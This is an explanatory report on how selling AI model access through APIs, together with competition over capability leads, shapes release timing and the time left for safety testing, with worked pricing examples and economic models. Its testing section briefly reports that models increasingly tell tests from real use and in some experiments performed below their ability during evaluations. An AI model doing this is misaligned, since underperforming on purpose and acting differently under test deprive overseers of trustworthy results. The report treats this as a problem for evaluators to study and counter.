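# Why companies that sell AI models through APIs keep releasing stronger ones, and what this does to safety testing

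## How access to models is sold and how models are tested before release

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of large AI models sell businesses access to them through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Customers pay by the amount of text processed. Before releasing a new model, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone do serious harm and whether its safeguards hold. The model earns nothing from customers until the tests end. A common argument is that selling access this way rewards frequent releases of stronger models and so leaves less time for safety testing.

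### From a request to a bill

Suppose a law firm has a program that summarises contracts. The program sends the text of a contract over the internet with an instruction, the name of the chosen model and a key that identifies the firm's account. The provider's computers split the text into tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rough rate of four characters, or three quarters of an English word, per token. After processing the input, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and the provider returns the answer with a count of the tokens used.

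Customers pay per token, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens, which are intermediate working produced before the answer. Google charges its output price for these tokens, so a customer can pay for far more text than the answer contains.

Say the contract runs to 30,000 words, or about 40,000 tokens. The model generates 6,000 tokens of reasoning and a summary of 2,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model, the company's most capable one on general sale for technical work, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The bill is then:

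40,000 × $8 / 1,000,000 + 8,000 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $0.32 + $0.32 = $0.64

The table below shows what the same job costs at the December 2026 list prices of several models. The other prices come from Anthropic's price documentation, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* and, for Google's model, Costbench's *All Google Gemini API Plans & Pricing*. The last column assumes that the same text is the same number of tokens for every model and that every model's reasoning is the same length, which is only roughly true.

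| Model (developer) | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Contract summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.64 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.32 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.32 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.16 |
| V4 Pro, off-peak (DeepSeek) | $0.66 | $1.98 | $0.04 |
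| V4 Flash, off-peak (DeepSeek) | $0.22 | $0.66 | $0.01 |

Actual bills can be higher or lower than list prices suggest. Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait for batch processing, and double for a faster mode of Fable 5.2. Large customers negotiate discounts. Text that a program sends repeatedly costs much less after the first time, because the provider can store the processed version. A second question about the same contract, asked while the stored copy lasts, would cost about 33 cents on Fable 5.2, nearly all of it for output.

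Processing one contract costs only a few cents or tens of cents, but a firm that processes a million would pay $640,000 with the most expensive model in the table and about $14,000 with the cheapest. The firm has reason to pay the difference only if the more expensive model does something the cheaper one can't.

### Who makes the model, who runs it and who routes the request

The company that runs a model for customers may not be the one that created it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) divides the market into creators, which train models; inference providers, which run them on their own or rented computers; and aggregators, which are marketplaces that pass requests on to providers. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, Anthropic creates the Claude models and runs them on its own platform, and customers can also reach them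 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

OpenRouter, the best-known aggregator, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers through a single connection. The customer names a model, and OpenRouter picks a provider for it, by default favouring cheap ones with no recent outage. It weights these by the inverse square of price, so a provider charging $1 is nine times as likely to get the request as one charging $3. Switching models takes a one-line edit to the customer's program. A careful firm will also want to check that its instructions still work and that the new answers are good enough, which can take much longer than the edit.

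The number of companies that can compete to sell access to a model depends on whether its developer publishes the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer of a closed model keeps them private, so customers can use the model only through the developer or its partners, on terms the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and sell access to it. For example, DeepSeek charges $0.22 per million input tokens at off-peak hours for its open-weight model V4 Flash, while Doubleword, which had no part in training it, charges $0.09. Hosts of the same model can undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of running it. A closed model competes only with other models, so its developer's margin depends heavily on how good those models are.

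Besides selling API access, developers can sell subscriptions to a chat application for a fixed monthly fee or use advertising to fund a free service. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) explains that Google's plans for its consumer application do not include API access. Subscription income does not rise when subscribers send more messages, and advertising income depends on how many people use the service and for how long. API customers pay in proportion to their use, so one that moves half its requests to a rival immediately pays the developer half as much. Pressure to have the best model should therefore be most direct in API sales. This pressure is hard to isolate because developers often sell the same model in several ways. Anthropic, for example, offers Fable 5.2 both to subscribers and through the API, so a late release delays income from both.

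### What training and serving cost

A developer pays for training once, before the first sale. It collects and cleans data, then runs pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the model further by rewarding wanted answers and penalising unwanted ones, or by having it practise a particular kind of task. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also says that training costs had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate at which the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

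Providers pay to serve each request. Input is cheaper to serve than output because the model can process all the input in one pass but needs a separate step for every output token. This is a large part of why output from the American models in the table is priced at five times the input rate. If a provider sells *Q* tokens at an average price *p*, and each costs *c* to serve, it earns (*p* − *c*) × *Q* towards the cost of training the model. By the time a finished model reaches its testers, the developer has already spent the training money and cannot recover it by changing the release date. A week's delay costs the developer that week's margin on the new model, minus whatever its older model earns from the same customers in the meantime. For a company with a good older model, this can be much less than the new model's full sales.

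A model with more parameters usually costs more to serve, because each token requires more arithmetic and the model fills more memory. Designing a model to use only some of its parameters for each token can weaken this link between size and cost. According to Doubleword, V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for any one token.

A more capable model is also no longer necessarily a larger one. Bengio and colleagues write that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while the model is in use, though bigger pre-training runs still help. That extra computation is mostly longer reasoning before the answer, which the customer pays for by the token. Doubleword reports that the July 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash produced substantially stronger results than the preview version of V4 Pro, a line priced at three times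 as much as Flash. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, and Anthropic cut the price by a fifth. Post-training can start from an existing model, so a developer can release a stronger one without first repeating months of pre-training. The tests before release may therefore take up a larger share of the time between models.

### What testers do before a release

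Testing starts while the model is still in training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy of typically repeating its evaluations "as a frontier AI nears or completes training". The paper scores that policy zero for evaluation frequency because it sets no fixed interval.

Dangerous-capability tests assess whether a model has knowledge or skills that would help with harmful acts such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Testers prefer to use a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, with the filters around it switched off, because a refusal conceals what the model can do and a user may later find a way past it.

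Other tests examine the safeguards. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and try to get the model to do what it should refuse, using different wordings or tricks. Bengio and colleagues caution that the results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model has. A red team may therefore find no weaknesses even when the model has many.

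Testers also examine how the model behaves, such as whether it deceives users or exploits loopholes in a task. This has become harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested. In some experiments, they have performed below their ability during an evaluation. To get trustworthy results, testers have to build situations realistic enough to pass for ordinary work.

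Developers give some of this work to third-party evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. One reason is that a company's own staff may not examine a product critically enough when it is about to launch. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues more strongly that companies design their own evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, and that competitive pressure shortens the time for adversarial testing. Outside evaluators are only partly free of the same pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer that grants access to non-public information can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

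When testing reveals a problem, the developer can train the model further, tighten a filter or restrict who may use certain functions. Each fix requires more testing, because it can fail or break something that worked before.

More money can shorten some of this work. A developer with enough chips can run thousands of automated test questions at once, and more red-teamers can try more attacks in a week, if there are qualified people to hire. But developers cannot fix a fault until someone finds it, or retest the model until the fix is ready. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to work on a problem for days, and running more copies side by side does not shorten a trial of a task that takes the model four days. A study of whether the model helps beginners in a laboratory takes as long as the beginners need to do the work. Outside evaluators also need time to agree terms, set up secure access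 and understand an unfamiliar model.

According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), evaluators with one to three weeks of access can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities, using existing tests and standard prompting methods. They usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or rerun those that failed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but evaluators have often had much less. The paper assumes that the number of staff stays the same however long access lasts, so part of the benefit it attributes to longer access comes from additional hours of expert work, which a bigger team could supply sooner.

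During longer testing, the developer may keep changing the model, so that after 20 business days the version being tested differs from the one about to be released. Evaluators can reduce the delay by starting on earlier versions, but they risk studying a model that nobody will use. Some problems appear only in use, when customers connect the model to new software or attackers think of new methods. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. An extra week before release is most useful when testers have work left that they could not do as well afterwards.

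### The argument in four links

The claim that API sales reduce safety testing is a chain of four claims:

1. Customers pay for a capability lead. A developer can charge well above the cost of serving only while its best model is more useful than the best alternative a customer can buy.
2. Leads are short. Rivals soon offer something as good, or nearly as good at a much lower price.
3. Sellers must therefore release often, because income from each model falls once the others catch up.
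4. Testing time is cut, because every week of it uses up part of a short lead.

Bengio and colleagues warn that a company risks losing market share to less cautious competitors if it delays a release for additional testing. However, competition does not necessarily reduce testing. Customers might stay with a familiar model after a better one appears. A company that has lost its lead might compete on price or reliability while it takes longer over its next model. A company that releases a model every two months might still test each one thoroughly by hiring more testers and starting earlier.

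Few kinds of evidence cover the whole chain from customer demand to safety testing. Usage records and buyer surveys can show whether customers pay for a more capable model and how quickly they switch when its lead disappears, but not how a developer chose its release date. Company filings help show how much companies earn from their APIs and what it costs them to earn it. Economic models connect leads to prices, and rivalry to early release, under assumptions that may not hold in the real market. Laboratory experiments can test whether people in a race accept more risk to get ahead. Evidence about the effect on testing comes from published testing periods and from releases that a company delayed or withheld. Laws and company policies also matter here because they can set a minimum amount of testing that competition cannot reduce. Even a short testing period doesn't show that competition was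 the cause, since a company with no rivals might also have chosen to test for a week.

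## Economic theory of why a better model earns a margin

The argument begins with the claim that customers pay extra for a model that is more capable than its competitors. Analysis of this claim usually starts with a theory of price competition that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand proposed in 1883.

### Two identical models

Suppose two developers sell models that do the same work equally well, and each spends $0.40 to serve one more task (its marginal cost). If both charge $1.00, they split the customers and earn $0.60 on each task. A developer that cuts its price to $0.99 wins all the customers and nearly doubles its profit. The other then does better by charging $0.98, and the cuts continue until both charge $0.40. Neither can then gain by changing its price, because it would sell at a loss if it charged less and have no customers if it charged more.

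Neither developer recovers any of its training costs. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, call these costs sunk because the developer has already spent the money. Any price above $0.40 is therefore better than losing the sale. A developer that foresees the price war has no reason to train a copy of an existing model.

The result depends on strict assumptions, including that both sellers have the same costs. If one can serve a task for $0.25, it can charge just under $0.40, keep all the customers and earn almost $0.15 a task without a better model. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes a marketplace that works on this principle. Providers bid their cost of serving a task at a guaranteed quality, and the lowest qualified bidder wins but receives a price set by the next-lowest bid. The winner's margin is therefore its cost advantage over the runner-up.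 In the paper's tests, this margin varied considerably with the task and the quality demanded.

Bertrand's argument also assumes that either seller could serve the whole market, but AI developers are often short of chips. If customers want 100 million tasks a day and each developer can handle only 60 million, the more expensive seller still gets the 40 million that its rival can't handle. Both can then charge more than cost for identical models, until new data centres open.

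### What the quality gap is worth

Now suppose one model is better in a way that all customers recognise, which economists call vertical differentiation. A task is worth $10 to the customer if done correctly and nothing otherwise. The rival's model succeeds 70% of the time and costs $0.50, so it leaves the customer $7.00 − $0.50 = $6.50 better off on average. The leader's model succeeds 80% of the time, which is worth $8.00 on average, so the leader can charge up to $1.50 before the customer does better with the rival.

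In general, let *V* be the value of a correct result, *s*<sub>L</sub> and *s*<sub>R</sub> the success rates of the leader and the rival, and *p*<sub>L</sub> and *p*<sub>R</sub> their prices. The customer picks the leader as long as

*s*<sub>L</sub>*V* − *p*<sub>L</sub> ≥ *s*<sub>R</sub>*V* − *p*<sub>R</sub>, which means *p*<sub>L</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>R</sub> + *V*(*s*<sub>L</sub> − *s*<sub>R</sub>).

The leader's premium over the rival's price can't exceed *V*(*s*<sub>L</sub> − *s*<sub>R</sub>), the value of the quality gap. If the rival raises *s*<sub>R</sub> to 78% and keeps its price, the most the leader can charge falls to $0.50 + $0.20 = $0.70. With a serving cost of $0.40, the leader's maximum margin drops from $1.10 to $0.30, though its model is unchanged. To earn back $500 million of training costs, it needs about 455 million tasks at a margin of $1.10, and almost 1.7 billion at $0.30.

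A rival that sells nothing at $0.50 also has reason to cut its price. If its serving cost is $0.40 too, it can cut its price to $0.40. The leader's margin then equals the value of the gap in success rates, which is $1.00 when the rival succeeds 70% of the time and $0.20 when it succeeds 78% of the time.

The same gap in success rates can be worth much more or much less than this. If a wrong answer also causes $20 of damage, each percentage point of reliability is worth 30 cents instead of 10, and the leader in the first case could charge $3.50. But suppose that the customer can spot wrong answers for free and try again until one is right. Every task then gets done eventually, and the better model only saves attempts. The rival needs 1.43 attempts on average, costing $0.71. The leader needs 1.25, so it can charge no more than $0.57. (This assumes that each attempt is independent. A model that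 fails once may well fail again for the same reason, which would help the leader.)

In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a theory of service firms that use AI, buyers choose the lowest price per unit of quality, so a firm whose service is λ times as good as the generic one can charge at most λ times as much. By this rule, a model that is 80/70 times as reliable is worth only 14% more, which gives the same $0.57. A small capability lead therefore supports a large premium mainly on tasks where mistakes are expensive or hard to notice.

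Switching to a better offer takes work in practice, although the argument so far has treated it as immediate. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a customer may have to adapt its application even when two models score alike on benchmarks, because rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can change which model performs better. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has also identified technical switching costs as a reason customers may stay with a supplier.

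Suppose checking and adapting an application for a rival's model costs $20,000, and the rival offers equal quality for $0.20 less per task. A customer with 100,000 tasks a month would recover the cost of switching in one month, while a customer with 1,000 would need more than eight years. Switching costs can thus help a developer keep its income from small customers, but its largest customers may still gain by leaving. They also make new customers more valuable, because a customer that builds its software around a model may stay after better models appear. This gives developers a reason to release sooner to win such customers.

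### Customers who want different things

If one model's success rate is 10 percentage points higher than another's, the difference is worth $1.00 on a $10 task but only one cent on a 10-cent task. A company that prices the best model for $10 tasks will lose the 10-cent tasks to cheaper models, so several models of different quality can be profitable at once.

Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, worked out when this happens. In their model, firms decide whether to enter a market, then choose a quality, then set a price. Buyers' incomes range evenly from *a* to *b*, and richer buyers will pay more for quality. Production costs are zero. If two firms choose the same quality, Bertrand competition drives the price to zero. They therefore choose different qualities, *u*<sub>1</sub> and the higher *u*<sub>2</sub>, and both make a profit. When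 the qualities are close, their revenues are:

Better product: ((2*b* − *a*)/3)² × (*u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>)/*u*<sub>2</sub>

Worse product: ((*b* − 2*a*)/3)² × (*u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>)/*u*<sub>1</sub>

If the richest buyer earns three times as much as the poorest, the better product brings in almost 25 times as much revenue as the worse one. Halving the gap as a share of *u*<sub>2</sub> halves the leader's revenue. But the follower's revenue also shrinks as the gap closes, because the two companies compete harder on price. Contrary to the picture of an all-out race, a company in second place may do better by staying there and selling at a low price than by catching up.

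This arrangement does not last if three or more firms are already in the market. The firm with the lowest quality earns nothing, so it has reason to raise its quality. Shaked and Sutton show that at least two firms end up offering the highest quality available and that no firm earns anything. Firms that foresee this stay out, so only two enter.

The figure of two products depends on the assumption that the richest buyer earns between two and four times as much as the poorest. A wider income range leaves room for more products. The value of API tasks varies far more than fourfold, and the cheapest and most expensive AI models on sale differ about sixtyfold in output price. The economic model also fixes the highest achievable quality, whereas AI developers keep raising it.

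A developer's cheaper models also limit what it can charge for its best one. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) analyzes a single seller that can't tell which customers would pay more. If its cheaper version is nearly as good as its best one, everyone buys the cheaper version unless the seller makes it noticeably worse or charges less for the best one. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Sol at a quarter of the price of GPT-6.2 Astra. If Sol were the 78% model at $0.50 in the example above and Astra were the 80% model, OpenAI could charge no more than $0.70 for Astra, even with no competitors.

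Michael Spence's *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) concerns how much quality a monopolist provides. The seller looks at what an improvement is worth to the marginal customer, the one who is only just willing to buy, because the price can't exceed what that customer will pay. If the marginal customer uses the model to summarise emails, a single price can't capture much of what a better model is worth to a customer designing drugs. The seller can capture more of that value by selling separate models at separate prices.

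Customers can also disagree about which model is better, a situation economists call horizontal differentiation. At the same price, one customer may prefer the faster model and another the one that can read longer documents. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, argues that this matters especially for AI because companies release more capable models many times a year and no company can expect to always have the best one. A company whose model suits some customers well can still charge them more than cost. Fradkin also describes multi-homing, in which one customer uses several models. A developer can then keep part of a customer's business by being the best at one kind of task.

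Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, include such differences in taste in a formula for the margin that a developer sets at launch:

(*p* − *c*)/*p* = 1/(λ(1 − *S*) + ε)

Here *p* is the price, *c* is the marginal cost, and *S* is the developer's share of the market. λ measures how readily customers change models when prices change, and ε measures how much they cut their use when the price rises. If λ is 3 and ε is zero, a developer with a tiny share earns a margin of a third of its revenue, and one with 40% of the market earns 56%. In this economic model, a developer without a lead still earns a margin, but on few customers. A better AI model mostly brings in more business, and the larger share then allows a somewhat higher margin.

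### Selling access when a free model exists

Open-weight models make the rival's price very low. In Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, a firm sells API access to model A, of quality *q*<sub>A</sub>, while anyone can use model B, of quality *q*<sub>B</sub>, for free. Software producers differ in how useful AI is to them. Each chooses the model that leaves it with more profit after paying for access and for the computing it uses. With the constants gathered into *C*, the number of producers that pay for model A is

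*Q* = *C* + ((1 − α)/*g*) × ln(*G*/*P*), where *G* = *q*<sub>A</sub><sup>α/(1−α)</sup> − *q*<sub>B</sub><sup>α/(1−α)</sup>.

Demand rises with the quality lead, *G*, and falls with the price of access, *P*. The lead is measured by its effect on producers' profits. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly producers' earnings respond to quality and computing, and *g* sets how quickly AI's usefulness falls from one producer to the next.

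The lead, *G*, and the price affect which producers buy only through their ratio. If an improvement in the free model halves *G*, the firm must halve its price to keep the same customers. If it keeps its price, it loses as much as 38% of all the producers in the market under Habibi's baseline values (α = 0.45 and *g* = 1). Habibi chose those values for illustration, so the proportional relationship matters more than the percentage.

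Habibi proves that a firm planning to keep its model closed should charge less than the price that would maximise its immediate revenue. At a higher price, more producers leave for the free model and help to improve it, which reduces the firm's lead in later periods.

A firm with a small lead may do better by giving its model away. It loses API income, but outsiders improve the model, which helps the applications the firm owns. In data on actual releases, Habibi found that models with a 10-point larger lead over the best open model, on a 100-point benchmark, were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released openly.

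Two simplifications limit how far the equation applies to API sales: customers pay a fixed fee per period instead of by the token, and the firm has no serving costs. The free model also takes computing to run, which Jamison and Yu count as its effective price, so an API seller with efficient hardware can charge something even if its model is no better.

Developers can also profit from their own applications. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a company that sells API access and runs an application that competes with its API customers. The company can win users for its application by giving those customers slower or less reliable service, but it loses API revenue as the customers leave or choose another supplier. A company that earns most of its profit from a popular coding tool can accept a thin API margin and may feel less pressure to have the best model on the API. It still needs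 a good model if users choose the tool for the model inside it.

### How large a model to train

A better model can bring in more revenue and still be a bad investment. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, ask how large a model a firm should train if it wants the most profit and has no competitors. They write the price at which it can sell *t* tokens from a model of quality *q* as

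*p* = ω*f*(*q*) − δ*t*, with *f*(*q*) = (1 − *q*<sup>−γ</sup>)/γ.

Economists call this an inverse demand function because it gives the price for a quantity instead of the reverse. ω and δ are constants. The function *f* comes from assuming that each customer has a minimum acceptable quality and pays nothing for a model below it, so a better model meets more customers' minimums. When γ is −1, each equal increase in quality adds the same number of customers. When γ is higher, each increase adds fewer customers than the one before. At γ = 0, *f*(*q*) is the logarithm of *q*.

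The firm chooses the number of parameters, *n*, and the number of training tokens, *d*. More of both improves quality, with diminishing returns. If a dollar buys *E* arithmetic operations, training costs 6*nd*/*E* dollars and serving *t* tokens costs 2*nt*/*E* dollars. Extra parameters therefore raise both the cost of training and the cost of every token the firm sells. Beyond some size, the higher price that a better model commands no longer covers these added costs.

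The best model size depends on hardware and data. When data is plentiful, cheaper computing favours larger models. If γ is 0, the best number of parameters grows at most in proportion to *E*; if γ is −1, it grows at most as *E*<sup>1.43</sup>. Once the firm has used all the data it can get, extra parameters add nothing, so cheaper hardware lowers the cost of training but doesn't justify a larger model.

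Hao and Merrill find that, under these limits, the industry's growth fits profit-seeking behaviour only if γ is about −0.77, so that demand rises almost in line with quality. But they compare the fivefold annual growth in computation with a limit on growth in spending. Computing became 1.37 times cheaper each year, so spending grew about 3.65-fold, which by their own formula fits a γ of about −0.62. That growth is also within the separate 4.11-fold limit they derive for γ = 0. Their model therefore doesn't show that developers are spending too much on training.

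The theory also leaves out longer reasoning and post-training. Post-training adds no parameters, so it avoids the higher serving cost that limits model size in this theory. Upgrading one base model frequently may be more profitable than occasionally releasing a larger one.

Hao and Merrill model a monopolist, and they say that competition could change the result. In the worked example, the leader can't charge for any quality that a rival's model also has, but it can still charge 10 cents more for each further percentage point of reliability, whether the rival is at 70% or 78%. This suggests that competition can leave a developer with little profit from its current model but as much reason as before to improve it, provided that the new lead lasts long enough to pay for the training.

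### Why a leader may be slower than a challenger

A new model partly competes with its developer's old one. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the monopolist already has profits to lose. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Suppose a leader earns $100 million a month from its current model and would earn $120 million from a better one. Releasing the better model would add only $20 million a month. A challenger that now earns nothing would gain everything it earned from the same model. Even if the leader cut its price in response and left the challenger with $60 million a month, the challenger would gain three times what the leader would have gained by releasing the model itself.

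A leader gains more from releasing a stronger model when it expects to be overtaken. Suppose it would earn $30 million a month with an outdated model and $120 million by releasing first and staying ahead. The release is then worth $90 million a month to the leader, more than the challenger stands to gain. A leader with no close rivals can therefore wait, but one with a rival close behind may have the most to lose by waiting.

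Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a theory of economic growth on this kind of replacement in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992). Each innovation improves on the last, like a step up a ladder, and the innovator earns monopoly profits until someone takes the next step. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) applies the same mechanism to research firms that use AI. If profit is π a year, the interest rate is *r* and a better product arrives on average *h* times a year, an innovation is worth

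π/(*r* + *h*).

If a model earns $1 billion a year, the interest rate is 10%, and a better rival arrives every six months on average, the model is worth about $476 million. If a better rival arrives every three months on average, it is worth about $244 million. A model that cost $300 million to train would therefore make money at the slower pace and lose money at the faster one. Shorter leads make each week on sale more valuable, but they make developers less willing to pay for the next model. The pace can't keep rising unless training gets cheaper or the market grows.

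In the basic version of Aghion and Howitt's theory, the current leader does no research and leaves the next innovation to outsiders because, as Arrow argued, a new product would replace profits the leader already earns. AI companies, however, regularly replace their own best models. Later versions of the theory fit them better, because in those versions firms with similar technology invest to get ahead of each other.

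Zhang and colleagues derive how fast a model that stays the same should lose its share of the market when its rivals keep up with the frontier:

Rate of decline = θ(1 − *s*)*g*

Here *s* is the model's market share, *g* is the yearly growth of the best available capability, and θ is how strongly customers respond to capability. With θ = 2 and *g* = 1, a model with a small share would keep about 14% of that share after a year. Zhang and colleagues call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Under their assumptions, the race would continue even if every developer of closed models stopped improving them, because open-weight models would keep getting better and taking customers.

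### Predictions that usage records can test

These theories disagree about what customers should do when a better or cheaper model appears. Records of prices and tokens sold can help to tell them apart:

- If customers pay for relative quality, an unchanged model should lose business when rivals release better ones. It should lose business fastest in work where mistakes are expensive or hard to notice.
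- A shrinking lead should push down the leader's price in the worked example. In Zhang and colleagues' model, developers set prices at launch and rarely change them, so the price should hold while customers leave.
- If customers have a minimum acceptable quality, they should move simple tasks to cheap models first and keep paying for the best model on hard ones.
- If tastes differ, overtaken models should keep some customers even when a better model costs no more, and many applications should use several models at once.
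- If switching costs matter, customers with the most tasks should move first, and new applications should adopt new models sooner than established ones.
- If scarce computing supports prices, companies hosting the same open-weight model should charge well above cost during shortages and cut their prices as capacity grows.

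## Economic models of when to release and how much to test

A developer that earns a margin only while its model leads has a reason to release early. The strength of that reason depends on what its rivals do while it tests.

### The cost of four more weeks

Suppose a new model would bring in $50 million a week more than its developer's older one until a rival releases something as good, 16 weeks from now. Releasing it today would bring in an extra $800 million. If the developer tests for four more weeks and the rival's release date doesn't change, the developer gives up $200 million, a quarter of that extra revenue. If the rival's release were only eight weeks away, the same tests would cost the developer half of the extra revenue.

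If the rival also waits four weeks, the lead still lasts 16 weeks. The developer earns the same $800 million four weeks later, which costs it about $6 million at an interest rate of 10% a year. Testing therefore costs more than 30 times as much when the rival doesn't wait.

Developers rarely know when a rival will release. If the rival has the same chance of releasing each week and takes 16 weeks on average, it has a 22% chance of releasing during the four weeks of testing, and the developer's expected loss is $177 million. If the rival takes eight weeks on average, the chance rises to 39%.

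The developer has to weigh this cost against what the tests might find. Suppose four more weeks of testing have a 5% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise cost the developer $1 billion in lost customers and legal claims, and cost other people $9 billion. The tests are then worth $50 million to the developer and $500 million to everyone, including the developer. A developer that would lose $200 million by waiting skips the tests, but if its rival waits too, it runs them out of self-interest.

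Some useful tests don't pay for the developer, even without a race. If the tests have a 0.5% chance of finding the fault, they are worth $5 million to the developer and $50 million to everyone, so the developer won't spend $6 million on them. Developers have too little reason to test because some of the harm from a fault falls on outsiders, which economists call an externality.

A short lead also makes fast testing more valuable. The developer in this example would pay up to $50 million to finish the same tests a week sooner. If extra staff or chips can speed up the work, competition may lead developers to expand their testing teams instead of cutting tests.

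### A race to release first

So far this section has treated the rival's release date as fixed, but the rival faces the same choice. Economists model this as a preemption game, in which each firm acts earlier than it would like in order to act before the other. The standard method comes from *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985). *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies it to AI.

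In Qi's game, two firms start developing at time 0. The quality of a firm's model, *q*(*t*), rises with development time, at first quickly and then more slowly. The first firm to release gets a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the second gets 1 − α. If they release at the same moment, each gets half. Later income is worth less, at a discount rate *r*. If customers value a model in proportion to its quality, a firm that releases at time *t* and gets a share *s* earns

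e<sup>−*rt*</sup> × *q*(*t*) × *s*.

A firm with no rival keeps developing as long as quality grows, in percentage terms, faster than the discount rate. If quality is *q*(*t*) = 1 − e<sup>−*t*</sup>, which starts at 0 and approaches 1, and the discount rate *r* is 0.25, the firm releases at about *t* = 1.61, when quality has reached 0.80.

A firm with a rival compares leading with following. Once the other firm has released, the follower no longer needs to hurry, so it waits until 1.61 and takes the smaller share. If the leader's share α is 0.6, the follower earns 0.4 × 0.535 = 0.214, where 0.535 is the discounted value of the whole market at that date. A firm that leads at time *t* earns 0.6 × e<sup>−0.25*t*</sup> × (1 − e<sup>−*t*</sup>). This is less than 0.214 if the firm releases very early, because the model is still poor. Leading and following become equally profitable at about 0.52,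 which Qi calls the preemption time. At any later date both firms would rather lead, so each tries to release just before the other, and the first release happens at about 0.52.

| Share of the first firm | First release | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no rival) | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Qi also finds that more competitors lead to earlier releases, because more followers split the share the leader doesn't take. Adding a third firm to the 60% case moves the first release from 0.52 to 0.21. But this assumes that the leader keeps 60% however many rivals it has. The preemption time depends only on the ratio of the leader's share to a follower's, so it would not change if a new firm took business from both in proportion to their shares.

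The payoffs in Qi's model imply that one firm releases early and the other much later, although the paper has both releasing at the preemption time, 0.52. If both did so, each would get half the market and earn 0.178, but either could earn 0.214 by waiting until 1.61. With one early and one late release, both firms earn 0.214, which agrees with Fudenberg and Tirole's finding that, with two firms, the threat of preemption makes leading and following equally profitable. Qi takes a cluster of four major releases in November 2025 as confirmation that firms release together, but companies may release at similar times for other reasons, such as having bought the same new chips.

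The game also divides the market by release order alone, so a firm that is first by one day gets the same share as one that is first by a year. In the 60% case, the follower's model is about twice as good as the leader's and still gets only 40% of the market. That would suit a product that customers never replace. If API customers will pay more for a better model and can switch when one appears, a rushed release wins much less. Fudenberg and Tirole show that when the gain from being first is small enough, both firms waiting is also an equilibrium, meaning neither would do better by changing its own plan.

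Qi's game also assumes that harm falls as quality rises, so extra development time makes a model both better and safer. Experience with misuse suggests the opposite. Bengio and colleagues report that advances in AI's scientific abilities heightened concern about biological weapons, and that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. A firm in the game can't choose whether to spend a month strengthening its model or testing it. The game can therefore explain why a firm releases early, but it doesn't show that a model released later would be tested more.

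A developer can also release a model to some customers before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) studies this option for an AI model that helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. A pre-release lets defenders start repairs while attackers still have the previous generation, whereas a public release gives both groups the new model at once. The benefit of a pre-release depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, not on its overall capability. If the developer charges defenders for early access, it also recovers some of the income it would lose by delaying the public release.

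### When a disaster would hurt every company

The harm in Qi's game falls on outsiders. In other theories, the disaster is so large that it would ruin the developers too, which might give them a selfish reason for caution.

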